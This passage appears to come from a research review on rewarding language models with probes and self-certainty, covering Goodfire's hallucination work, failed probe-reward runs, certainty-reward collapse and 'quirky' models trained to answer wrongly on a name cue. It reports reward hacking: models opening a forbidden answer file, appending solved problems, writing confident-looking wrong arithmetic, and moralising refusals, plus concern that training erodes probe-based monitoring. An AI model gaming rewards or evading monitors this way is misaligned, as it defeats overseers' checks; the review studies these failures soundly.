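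Folding confidence was the wrong score for predicting binding. When the researchers predicted each binder together with its target, the median ipTM was 0.68 for the ten working binders and between 0.31 and 0.38 for their own designs. The ipTM score would have been a useful but imperfect warning, because some of the failed designs scored as well as some of the working binders.

The 22 designs failed in two ways. The smaller proteins stayed as single molecules but bound the target too weakly. The larger ones had better contact surfaces but greasy patches elsewhere, and they either stuck to each other or didn't dissolve. Carcelén and colleagues redesigned one of the failures to remove greasy residues outside the contact surface. The new versions were stable single molecules and bound the target, though only weakly.

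This kind of stickiness can be partly seen from the sequence, so it is an output-side signal. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (2026) describes a competition to design binders for immune cells that attack cancer. Only 707 of the 12,000 entries gave a significant response to the target, and teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026) reanalysed these designs along with 603 from another competition, and found that a low predicted tendency to clump was the most consistent sign of success in both. Combining several sequence-based filters raised the hit rate in the immune-cell data from 13.8% to 38.6%. The analysis was retrospective, and not every feature transferred between the competitions. For example, predicted disorder was related to success in both, but in opposite directions.

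## Rewarding a model with probes for hallucination

Unlike BindCraft, which leaves its structure predictor unchanged, training a language model on a probe's score changes the system that the probe was built to read. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on hallucinations, here meaning factual claims that a web search doesn't support. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models and uses the results to guide training. In February 2026 they reported that their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, had cut hallucinations by 58%. (The "features" are the outputs of small neural-network probes, so they aren't single directions that a person could name.)

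The probes' signal still tracked hallucination after the model was trained on it, as judged by another language model, the same one that labelled the probes' training data. The experiment can't show whether a specialist would agree with that grader.

### Four probes and a fact-checker

The model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Prasad and colleagues built the training data for their probes in four steps.

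1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out every checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a citation. There were about 65 per answer. It then checked each claim twice with a web search. About 65% were supported and 23% were not. The rest had too little evidence or got different verdicts in the two checks.
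3. The researchers showed Gemma each of the 1.1 million unsupported claims and told it that the claim might be wrong. Gemma could keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. Gemini, again with web search, graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error. Retractions are easier, and 69% of them withdrew the right thing.

Gemma claimed that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The Commission blocked it in 2019, so a successful correction would give that year. Gemma instead responded that it wasn't aware of a blocked deal in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a good retraction.

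The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's hidden states. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported (with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers). The other two supply the reward by estimating the probability that a correction or a retraction would pass Gemini's grading.

### From probe score to reward

Training used two copies of Gemma, a student that was updated and an original that stayed frozen. The probes read only the frozen copy's hidden states.

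The student wrote an answer, the frozen copy read it, and the probes flagged claims with at least a 70% probability of being unsupported. The procedure then sampled 32 responses to each flagged claim. The frozen copy read these too, and the matching probe gave each one a probability of success, *p*. The rewards were

correction: *p*, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95

retraction: 0.65 × (*p* − λ), with *p* − λ limited to the same range.

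Training made responses with above-average rewards more likely. Unreadable responses received a reward of −0.2, and vague ones received zero. The frozen copy of Gemma decided which responses were unreadable or vague, this time by answering in words.

The penalty on retracting, λ, rose whenever more than 40% of the responses were retractions and fell when fewer were. Without it, the student would probably have learned to retract nearly everything. After 60 training steps, the student was successfully retracting 50% of the hallucinations that the probes caught and correcting under 3%, fewer than before training. By step 360, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%. The total had hardly changed, but more readers would have received the right information.

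The reward also taught the student to give up almost any claim the probes flagged, even a true one. Keeping a flagged claim earned nothing, while any readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1. About 15% of the flags were false alarms. The original Gemma stood by its claim in 38% of those cases, but the trained model almost never did.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the trained model on 999 questions kept out of training. Gemini again extracted and checked the claims. The original model, writing alone, made 17.5 unsupported claims per answer, which is the baseline for all the percentages below.

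| System | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model, writing alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the graded responses, with probes and corrections | 39% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses to each flag | 58% |

Most of the 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on keeping the probes running while the model writes. When they flag a claim, the system inserts a correction or retraction and the model continues from there. This alone reduced the unsupported claims from 15.8 to 9.6 per answer, perhaps because later claims no longer built on earlier mistakes. The system then resolved about three of the 9.6 and spoiled about one true claim. The 58% is based on the 7.4 that remained, including the spoiled claim as a new hallucination.

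The increase from 31% to 57% is the fairest measure of what the training added, since both systems used probes and inserted a single response per flag. The model improved without saying much less. It made as many claims as before when writing on its own, and about 7% fewer with corrections inserted.

Inserted corrections sometimes went badly wrong. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, the model retracted a detail by saying it had never heard of the case. It then spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and taking back what it had said. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

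Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The largest change was a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of the other tests may have been too crude to detect damage. For example, the researchers measured the original model at 23% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Google had reported 84%. They think differences in prompting and scoring may explain the gap.

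Rewarding the model with probes saves money, but less than the reported costs suggest. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every response in the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times the $3,818 cost of computing the probe rewards. The smaller figure leaves out the labels, for which Gemini had already checked five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price per search, this comes to very roughly $58,000. With the labels included, the probes were five or six times cheaper for a single run, although later runs could reuse them.

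The researchers also tested whether Gemma could grade its own responses in words, without probes. For each flagged claim, they generated 256 responses with the original model and picked one. Picking by probe score resolved 34% of the hallucinations caught, compared with 22% when picking by Gemma's own marks out of ten and 17% with a single response. But the probes were trained on over 600,000 graded responses, while Gemma did its grading without any such training. As with ReXTrust, there is no comparison with a classifier that reads only the text and is trained on the same labels.

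### Gemini in place of an expert

Gemini labelled the training data and graded the final test, using the same instructions and search tool for both. The test could catch one important kind of failure, in which the student learns to write responses that score well with the probes but are no better. Gemini would have rejected such responses, and the share of resolved hallucinations wouldn't have tripled.

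The final test can't reveal Gemini's consistent mistakes. If many websites repeat a medical misconception, Gemini may mark it as supported. The probes then learn not to flag it, and the test counts it as correct. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand with their own searches, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini, and they report no review by specialists.

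An expert would also judge things that this test leaves out. It counts every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose weighs as much as a wrong middle name. It doesn't penalise a medical answer for omitting the one warning that matters. And it treats a retraction as a success, though a doctor who asked for a dose still doesn't have one. (In a separate comparison that did ask about completeness and clarity, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so it saw no overall change.)

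A small panel of physicians and lawyers could settle much of this, because about half of the test questions are medical or legal. They would need to grade the same answers from the original and trained models without knowing which model wrote each one.

### The case against training on probes

A probe is a useful check because its reading can differ from the impression the model's answer gives. An answer may look confident and well informed while the hidden states suggest that the model is guessing. Critics argue that training on the probe destroys this independence. Training favours any change that raises the reward, and the reward rises if the model makes fewer errors, but also if the probe stops detecting them. Both changes give the same score, so the score no longer shows which one happened.

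This is Goodhart's law again, but the loss is greater than with an ordinary reward. A developer can still look inside the model if a test suite stops being informative, but may have no other check if the tools for looking inside stop working. Many safety researchers therefore want to reserve these tools for inspecting finished models, and some call training on them "the most forbidden technique". They also worry that a developer with a method that appears to remove a fault has a strong incentive to use it and little incentive to find out whether it has only hidden the fault.

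The best argument for training on probes is that all training uses imperfect stand-ins. Companies already train models on human ratings and on reward models. A reward model is a language model with a small readout attached to its final hidden state, so it is not very different from a probe. Training only on outputs also doesn't guarantee that a model's internal states stay readable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared preference training guided by a probe with preference training guided by a classifier of the model's output, and found that probes detected toxicity much better after the probe-guided training. The advantage disappeared with supervised fine-tuning, so the training method matters as well as the signal.

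Whether a probe still works after being used as a reward is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between designs. In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, concedes that naive versions of the method fail in the way critics describe. He proposes training with one set of tools and inspecting with another, but admits that this is untested and that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together.

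### Three safeguards

Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the model instead of the student being trained. Changes to the student's hidden states therefore affect the reward only if they change the text it writes. This prevents the failure critics worry about most, in which the student evades the probes by rearranging its hidden states. But it also makes the probes work like any other second model that reads the output, and the student may still learn to write text that scores well but isn't good.

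A related safeguard is to pass no gradients through the probe. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters. If *s* is the probe's score for an output *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes it, the gradient of the average score is

∇E[*s*] = E[*s* ∇log π(*y*)] + E[∇*s*].

The term with log π makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The term with ∇*s* changes the hidden states so that the same text scores better. The second term drops out if training treats the score as a fixed number, and it is zero anyway if the score comes from a frozen copy of the model.

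The third idea is to choose features that are harder to change than the tendency to hallucinate. A model presumably uses its representation of whether a name is familiar for many purposes, and distorting it would damage other abilities. So it should be easier to train the model to write something different. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement reports that, in the experiment, changing behaviour did prove "far easier than changing representations".

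The experiment doesn't support that claim, because the probes never read the student's representations during training, so the student got no reward for changing them. A proper test would have to reward the student based on its own hidden states and see which changed first.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, first with hidden states from the trained model and then with hidden states from the frozen copy, and got the same success rate. This is weak evidence because, by then, choosing among 32 responses resolved only 55% of the hallucinations caught, compared with 52% for a single response, so even a badly damaged probe might have made little difference. The probes that detect hallucinations give better evidence, since they caught 62% of hallucinations in the original model and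 61% in the trained one, although their scores had never served as the reward.

A later study from the same company, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the safeguards separately. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on number puzzles and told it not to open a file that gave away the target. Ordinary training taught it to open the file every time. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this, and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. These results held whether the probe read a frozen model, the current model without gradients, or the current model with gradients.

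The probe's own accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through it, but only to between 87% and 90% in the other two set-ups. Guessing would give 50%. Avoiding gradients therefore mattered much more than freezing the reader, at least on this task. A newly fitted probe reached 97 or 98% in every case. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) likewise found that new probes separated harmful from harmless text about as well after training as before. But refitting needs fresh labels, which are easy to get only when a computer can supply them.

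Fel and colleagues also found a weakness that using a frozen copy does not fix. In another experiment, the whole reward came from a frozen copy's reading of how harmful an answer was. Harmful answers almost disappeared, and the original probe kept most of its accuracy. But after long enough training, the model produced repeated refusals or long moralising passages, which scored as harmless but were useless to the reader. Prasad and colleagues saw nothing like this in 360 steps, but they accept that further training might change the result.

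### A student project where the reward failed

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report a clear failure in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Their project, coursework for a reinforcement learning class at Stanford, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one kind of arithmetic puzzle and about $265 of computing, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. One advantage over the Goodfire study is that a simple program can check every answer exactly.

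In each puzzle, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. After the model was trained in the ordinary way on the checker's verdicts, a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of its reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether its answer would be right. The students then used the probe in several ways.

| Use of the probe | Accuracy | Comparison | Needs the exact checker? |
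|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 answers | 67.0% | 54.9% for one answer | No |
| Answer only the higher-scoring half of the problems | 98.0% | | No |
| Serve as the only reward | 32.1% | 57.2% before training | No |
| Multiply the checker's reward | 61.1% | 58.3% with the checker alone | Yes |
| Pick which attempts to train on | 59.8% | 58.3% with the checker alone | Yes |

When the probe was the only reward, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while the model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Nothing looked wrong for roughly the first 30 steps, so a trial that short would have missed the failure. In a second run, from a weaker starting model, accuracy fell by 22 points. Its answers came to look careful, with phrases such as "step by step" and "verified", but the arithmetic was wrong. In the probe's training data, answers in that style had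 tended to be right.

Multiplying the two scores was safe because a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Picking attempts was safe because the checker still set the reward. The small gains from both could be due to chance. The students also propose subtracting the average probe score of a model's other attempts from the checker's reward, which should make training steadier without changing its goal, but they haven't tested this. All the safe ways of using the probe in training therefore depend on an exact checker. Someone who needs a substitute for experts doesn't have one, but they can still use the probe to choose among finished answers.

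Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe becomes unsafe as the model gains "gradient access" to it. The phrase is misleading, because they used the probe's score as an ordinary reward and passed no gradients through it. In the work by Fel and colleagues, avoiding gradients helped to preserve the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy's result is better evidence that avoiding gradients doesn't by itself preserve the quality of the output.

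Several other differences could explain why Goodfire's version held up. The students call their reader frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest version of the model in every round, so it changed along with the model being trained. Their probe scored the output before the model had written its final equation, whereas Goodfire's scored the complete correction. Goodfire's probes had also learned from hundreds of thousands of failed corrections, many presumably as fluent as the successful ones, which makes style a less reliable clue. Goodfire's reward also included separate checks for vague or unreadable text. Its run was longer and used far larger batches, so less training doesn't explain the result.

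Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. A cheap first step would be to repeat the two failed runs with a reader that really stays frozen, since those runs and their evaluations cost about $185.

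## Rewarding a model for its own certainty

The probes that Goodfire and the Stanford students used as rewards were first trained on labelled answers. A model's certainty can be measured without labels, because anyone who runs the model can calculate it from the probabilities the model produces as it writes. If certainty worked as a reward, developers could train models on tasks that no expert had graded. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence, and a model's certainty is calculated without any such evidence.

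Researchers have tested the idea since May 2025, mostly on mathematics, where they can measure improvement with answer keys rather than expert judgement. Accuracy usually rises at first but tends to fall with longer training, in some runs to zero, while the model's certainty keeps growing.

### Self-certainty as the only reward

Self-certainty measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, which would mean that the model considered every token equally likely. For an answer of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* possible tokens,

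self-certainty = (1/*T*) Σₜ KL(*U* ‖ *p*ₜ) = −(1/(*TV*)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(*V* *p*ₜ(*j*)),

where *p*ₜ(*j*) is the probability of token *j* at step *t*, and *U* is the uniform distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The formula needs the full distribution at every step, so self-certainty is an internal signal.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, the self-certainty score is 0 if all four are equally likely. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is 0.43. At 0.97 and 0.01 it is 2.08, and at 0.997 and 0.001 it is 3.80. The last change hardly affects what the model will write, but it adds more to the score than the change from 0.7 to 0.97. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can always raise its score by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

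Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used this score as the only reward in a method they call Intuitor. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes seven solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. The procedure computes the self-certainty of every solution.
3. It subtracts the average for the seven solutions to the same problem and divides by their standard deviation.
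4. An update makes solutions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Apart from the reward, this is GRPO, a widely used training method that normally rewards solutions whose final answer matches the answer key. Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, and one pass through them took about 58 steps.

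### Gains in mathematics and code

The table gives scores in per cent for Intuitor and for GRPO trained with true answers. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting a program's output.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before training | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | True answers | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
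| | Self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Before training | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | True answers | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | Self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty gave scores within four points of those from rewarding true answers on the two small models, and slightly higher scores on the largest. With the self-certainty reward, the 3-billion-parameter model also got much better at writing programs, although it had trained only on mathematics. Self-certainty's advantage over true answers in programming almost disappeared at 14 billion parameters, and it depended on the penalty. Without it, the 3-billion model scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, lower than before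 training.

The smallest model went from 0.2% to 71% on GSM8K without seeing any answers. Most of the gain must have come from learning to respond properly, not from learning arithmetic, because before training the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Other starting scores also understate mathematical ability. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 55% on GSM8K and the newer Qwen3-14B at 48%, both below the 67% of the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. Training on true answers benefits from the same low starting point, so the comparison between rewards is still fair.

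Rewarding certainty also requires a model that already has some ability. When Zhao and colleagues tried the method on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, its MATH score started near zero and stayed there.

### The gains fade

A month later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained three Qwen base models on the same problems with self-certainty and two related rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level, but Qwen2.5-Math, which was already specialised in mathematics, kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

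Zhang and colleagues found that the early gains came mainly from following the required format, while reasoning improved only a little and got worse after step 20. Words such as "but" and "wait", which models often use when correcting a mistake, also became rarer. A reward for certainty discourages these words because they tend to occur where several continuations are plausible.

These results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the same problems with the same penalty and saw accuracy stay near its peak over two full passes. Small differences in set-up may explain the conflict, since Zhao and colleagues also found that their original prompt and learning rate made larger models collapse almost immediately.

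The trained model learned to exploit the reward when the frozen starting model calculated self-certainty. After about 100 steps, it began appending a second problem that it had already solved to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. The run stayed stable when the scorer was updated along with the model. In Goodfire's approach, by contrast, the frozen copy was the main safeguard. Updating the scorer was not a lasting solution, however, as later runs collapsed even with an updated scorer.

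### Why the same reward can help or hurt

A short derivation shows why a reward for certainty can produce both gains and losses. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus *b* times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, where a policy is the model's distribution over answers. For one question, with *r*(*y*) as the reward for answer *y*, the objective is

Σ π(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − *b* log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))] = *b* log *Z* − *b* KL(π ‖ π\*),

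where

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*

and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It is the starting policy multiplied by exp(reward/*b*) and renormalised.

Now let the reward be the log of the probability that the starting model gave the answer. Then exp(*r*/*b*) is π₀ raised to the power 1/*b*, and

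π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + 1/*b*).

If *b* is 0.25, training raises every probability to the fifth power and then renormalises. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 0.6 and the right one at 0.4. Their fifth powers are 0.078 and 0.010, so the wrong answer ends up at 0.88. If the right answer had started at 0.6, it would have risen to 0.88 instead. This process, called sharpening, makes the most likely answer more likely and never changes which answer that is.

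The change in average accuracy across a set of such questions depends on how often the right answer starts ahead. If the right answer leads on 70% of them, average accuracy rises from 54% to 65%. Accuracy can't go above 70%, however small *b* is. Asking the untrained model each question many times and taking the most common answer would give the same 70%.

In practice, the reward usually comes from the model being trained, which makes sharpening stronger. If the reward is the log of the current probability, the best policy for any *b* below 1 puts all the probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. Intuitor used a penalty of 0.005, but its rewards are on a different scale, so that value can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1.

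Even a right answer that starts out more likely than a wrong one can end up less likely, because these rewards score whole texts and a model can reach one answer by several routes. Suppose four different solutions lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.15, and one solution with a probability of 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6. If we raise each solution's probability to the fifth power and rescale so they sum to 1, the wrong answer's probability rises to 97%.

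He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the sharpening argument to self-certainty and several other rewards. They tested it by training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its preferred answer was right. The answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

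Self-certainty fits the derivation less well than log-probability does. It rewards text in which each next token is obvious, even if the model was unlikely to write that text in the first place. It therefore rewards repetition, whether or not the repeated statement is true.

### Collapse in longer runs

He and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of such rewards, published in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using five rewards and tuning four training settings. One reward was majority voting, which treats the most common answer among several attempts as correct. Training on this reward at first matched or beat training on true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell.

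The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers shorter and shorter, because every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy-based rewards led to padding and repetition. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, and neither led to collapse within one pass through the data. Nearly all settings eventually failed, though, and the most stable combination tested lasted about 1,000 steps.

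Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme failures in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, published in October. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The collapse isn't always complete. In another of the paper's comparisons, Intuitor peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

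In one of their examples, a model that had deteriorated gave a wrong answer with high certainty. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result. An early version of the model answered correctly. The final version calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 off its list of divisors, and then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. Its answer was wrong, but its self-certainty had risen from 93.7 to 101.6.

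Training must have changed how the model wrote its answers to all the problems, because sharpening the answer to each question separately can't explain a fall to zero. The untrained model already got about two-thirds of such problems right, so the right answer must have been its most likely one on most of them, and sharpening should have kept it that way.

### Why more problems make collapse likelier

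He and colleagues trained on subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, using majority voting and exactly 600 steps for every run. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Since all the runs were the same length, the number of problems itself seemed to matter.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation, also from October. The model has *N* problems, each with two possible answers, and the log-odds of one answer over the other on problem *i* are

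*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*.

Here *u*ᵢ is specific to problem *i*, and *v* is a preference that all problems share, such as a bias towards a particular answer. The number λ measures how strongly the shared preference affects each problem. Real networks have shared preferences because they use the same parameters for every problem.

Training on one problem changes both its own *u*ᵢ and *v*, so *v* gets *N* times as much training as each *u*ᵢ. While a problem is undecided, majority voting amplifies any small push from the shared preference. Once the leading answer has a probability above 79% (with three attempts per problem), such pushes die away. If there are few problems, training returns to each one often, and the model soon settles on separate answers. If there are many, most stay undecided long enough for the shared preference to take over, and the model gives every problem the same answer. Its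 attempts at each problem then always agree, so the reward is at its maximum, but accuracy is no better than chance.

The race gives a critical number of problems,

*N*c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ²*G*),

where δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the shared drift, and *G* is larger when the starting model is less confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and leading answers that started at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. This is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but the match means little because Ding chose the value of λ.

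Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. When Ding designed the network so that the shared preference cancelled out, it never collapsed. Adding the preference back caused collapse, and did so in nearly every run when the preference was strong enough.

The theory was less good at predicting which networks would fail. One network's starting confidence suggested it was almost completely safe, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced. This stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over.

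Both the theory and the subset experiments concern majority voting, so applying them to self-certainty is a guess. With self-certainty, the shared preference might be for a style of writing, such as repeated checking, that scores well on every problem. That would fit the divisor example and explain how accuracy could reach zero.

### When certainty is still a useful reward

Rewarding certainty is most likely to help when the model's most probable answer is already correct on most questions. The model must also have room to improve, as a base model does when its badly formatted answers understate its ability. A few hundred labelled questions would be enough to check both conditions before training.

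Training on a small set is safer. He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of one competition, using majority voting instead of the correct answers, and its accuracy on that competition and on another rose without collapsing. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong still improved results on other problems. They think such a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities.

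Stopping early also helps, but the reward doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising during the collapse. Someone has to measure accuracy on labelled questions during training. In most of Lu and colleagues' runs with simple variants of Intuitor, the best version came at step 20, and much of the gain was lost by step 40.

He and colleagues suggest that a short training run, continued until the model collapses, could help developers choose a base model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training on true answers. The paper describes this test as needing no labels, but measuring collapse does require them, because the paper defines it as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from true answers.

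### Selective feedback

Lu and colleagues tried to make self-certainty more reliable by using it more selectively. An answer's average can rise because obvious tokens become even more obvious, while the difficult steps stay uncertain. Their method, SIF, therefore compares answers at several levels of certainty:

1. For each of eight answers to a problem, it sorts the tokens from most to least certain and averages them in ten windows of 100 tokens.
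2. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training skips answers shorter than 550 tokens, as well as problems on which every remaining answer got the same reward.

The table shows average accuracy over 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The comparison favours Intuitor and training on true answers, because their scores come from their best versions, chosen with labels, while SIF's scores come from its last version.

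| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat rewards based on true answers on two of the three models, which is surprising because certainty can't contain more information about correctness than the answer key. This may be because skipping short answers encouraged longer reasoning. But in a separate test, Intuitor with the same length limit ended at 65.2%, compared with 72.7% for SIF, so length is at most part of the explanation.

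Simpler changes didn't prevent the collapse. When training rewarded the two most certain answers to each problem, accuracy on MATH fell from 75.9% at step 20 to 6.1% at the end. Throwing away a random 40% of the answers slowed the collapse, but accuracy still ended at 15.1%.

It is unclear whether SIF prevents collapse or only postpones it. With SIF, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end, while with Intuitor it fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. But these runs lasted only 115 steps, and the most stable runs by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to fail.

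### Buying labels where self-belief misleads

Another remedy is to use true answers for some of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (May 2026) confirmed that wrong majority votes cause the damage. When they removed the problems with wrong votes from training, performance stayed stable. Finding every wrong vote requires the true answer to every problem, so their method, CARE, obtains true answers for 20% of the training problems.

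CARE uses two small classifiers, which take as input the model's hidden states, the lengths of its answers and how much its attempts agree. The first estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right, and CARE keeps the problems with the most likely answers for training. For the rest, the second classifier estimates how much a true label would change the training update. CARE gets labels for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the others. It also retrains the classifiers on the new labels so that they adapt as the model changes.

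The next table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three Qwen3 base models, at the best point in each run.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

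CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the performance gap between training with no labels and training with all of them. Labelling randomly chosen problems didn't help, because the model still trained on wrong majority votes for the other 80%. Training on only the labelled problems worked better, so much of CARE's advantage may come from leaving some problems out of training. With 40% of problems labelled, the smallest model did as well as with all of them labelled.

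Here the internal signal only helps decide which cases need a true label, rather than replacing the labels. Even with the savings, labelling could take a lot of expert time in a field without answer keys. A fifth of DAPO-17k is about 3,400 problems. If each label took a clinician ten minutes, as grading a record summary did, labelling a fifth of a medical set the size of DAPO-17k would take about 570 hours for one pass. The labels collected also come mostly from cases where CARE predicts the model will be wrong, so measuring the model's overall accuracy would require a separate random sample.

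## Making a few expert labels go further

CARE uses its expert labels on the problems where they improve training most. Someone who only wants to judge a model's outputs can instead fit a probe on easy cases, which non-experts can label, and apply it to cases that only an expert could check. Or they can score every output with a signal that is easy to compute and have experts label a random sample, which shows how far off the scores are on average. The random sample is safer, because a probe can fail on hard cases without anyone noticing until an expert labels some.

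### Models trained to be wrong on cue

If a model represents correctness in much the same way whatever the difficulty, the direction a probe learns from labelled easy questions will also work on hard ones. To test this assumption, researchers need hard questions with known answers and a model that gets them wrong despite having the knowledge to get them right.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately trained models to give wrong answers in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make one systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so with Bob in the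 prompt the model accepts 312 + 45 = 457 and rejects 357.

The main experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers sorted each set by difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum.
2. They trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice.
3. They tested it on the hardest quarter, using only prompts with Bob, where the model had learned to answer wrongly.

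The best probe trained on easy labels reached an average AUROC of 0.79 against the true answers. A probe trained on Bob's mistaken labels scored 0.53, and one trained on true labels and tested on hard questions with Alice scored 0.87. The easy labels recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. The share ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for judging whether a review was positive, excluding two datasets where the gap was too small to measure. Two kinds of probe trained on all the questions without labels recovered only 15% and 36% on average.

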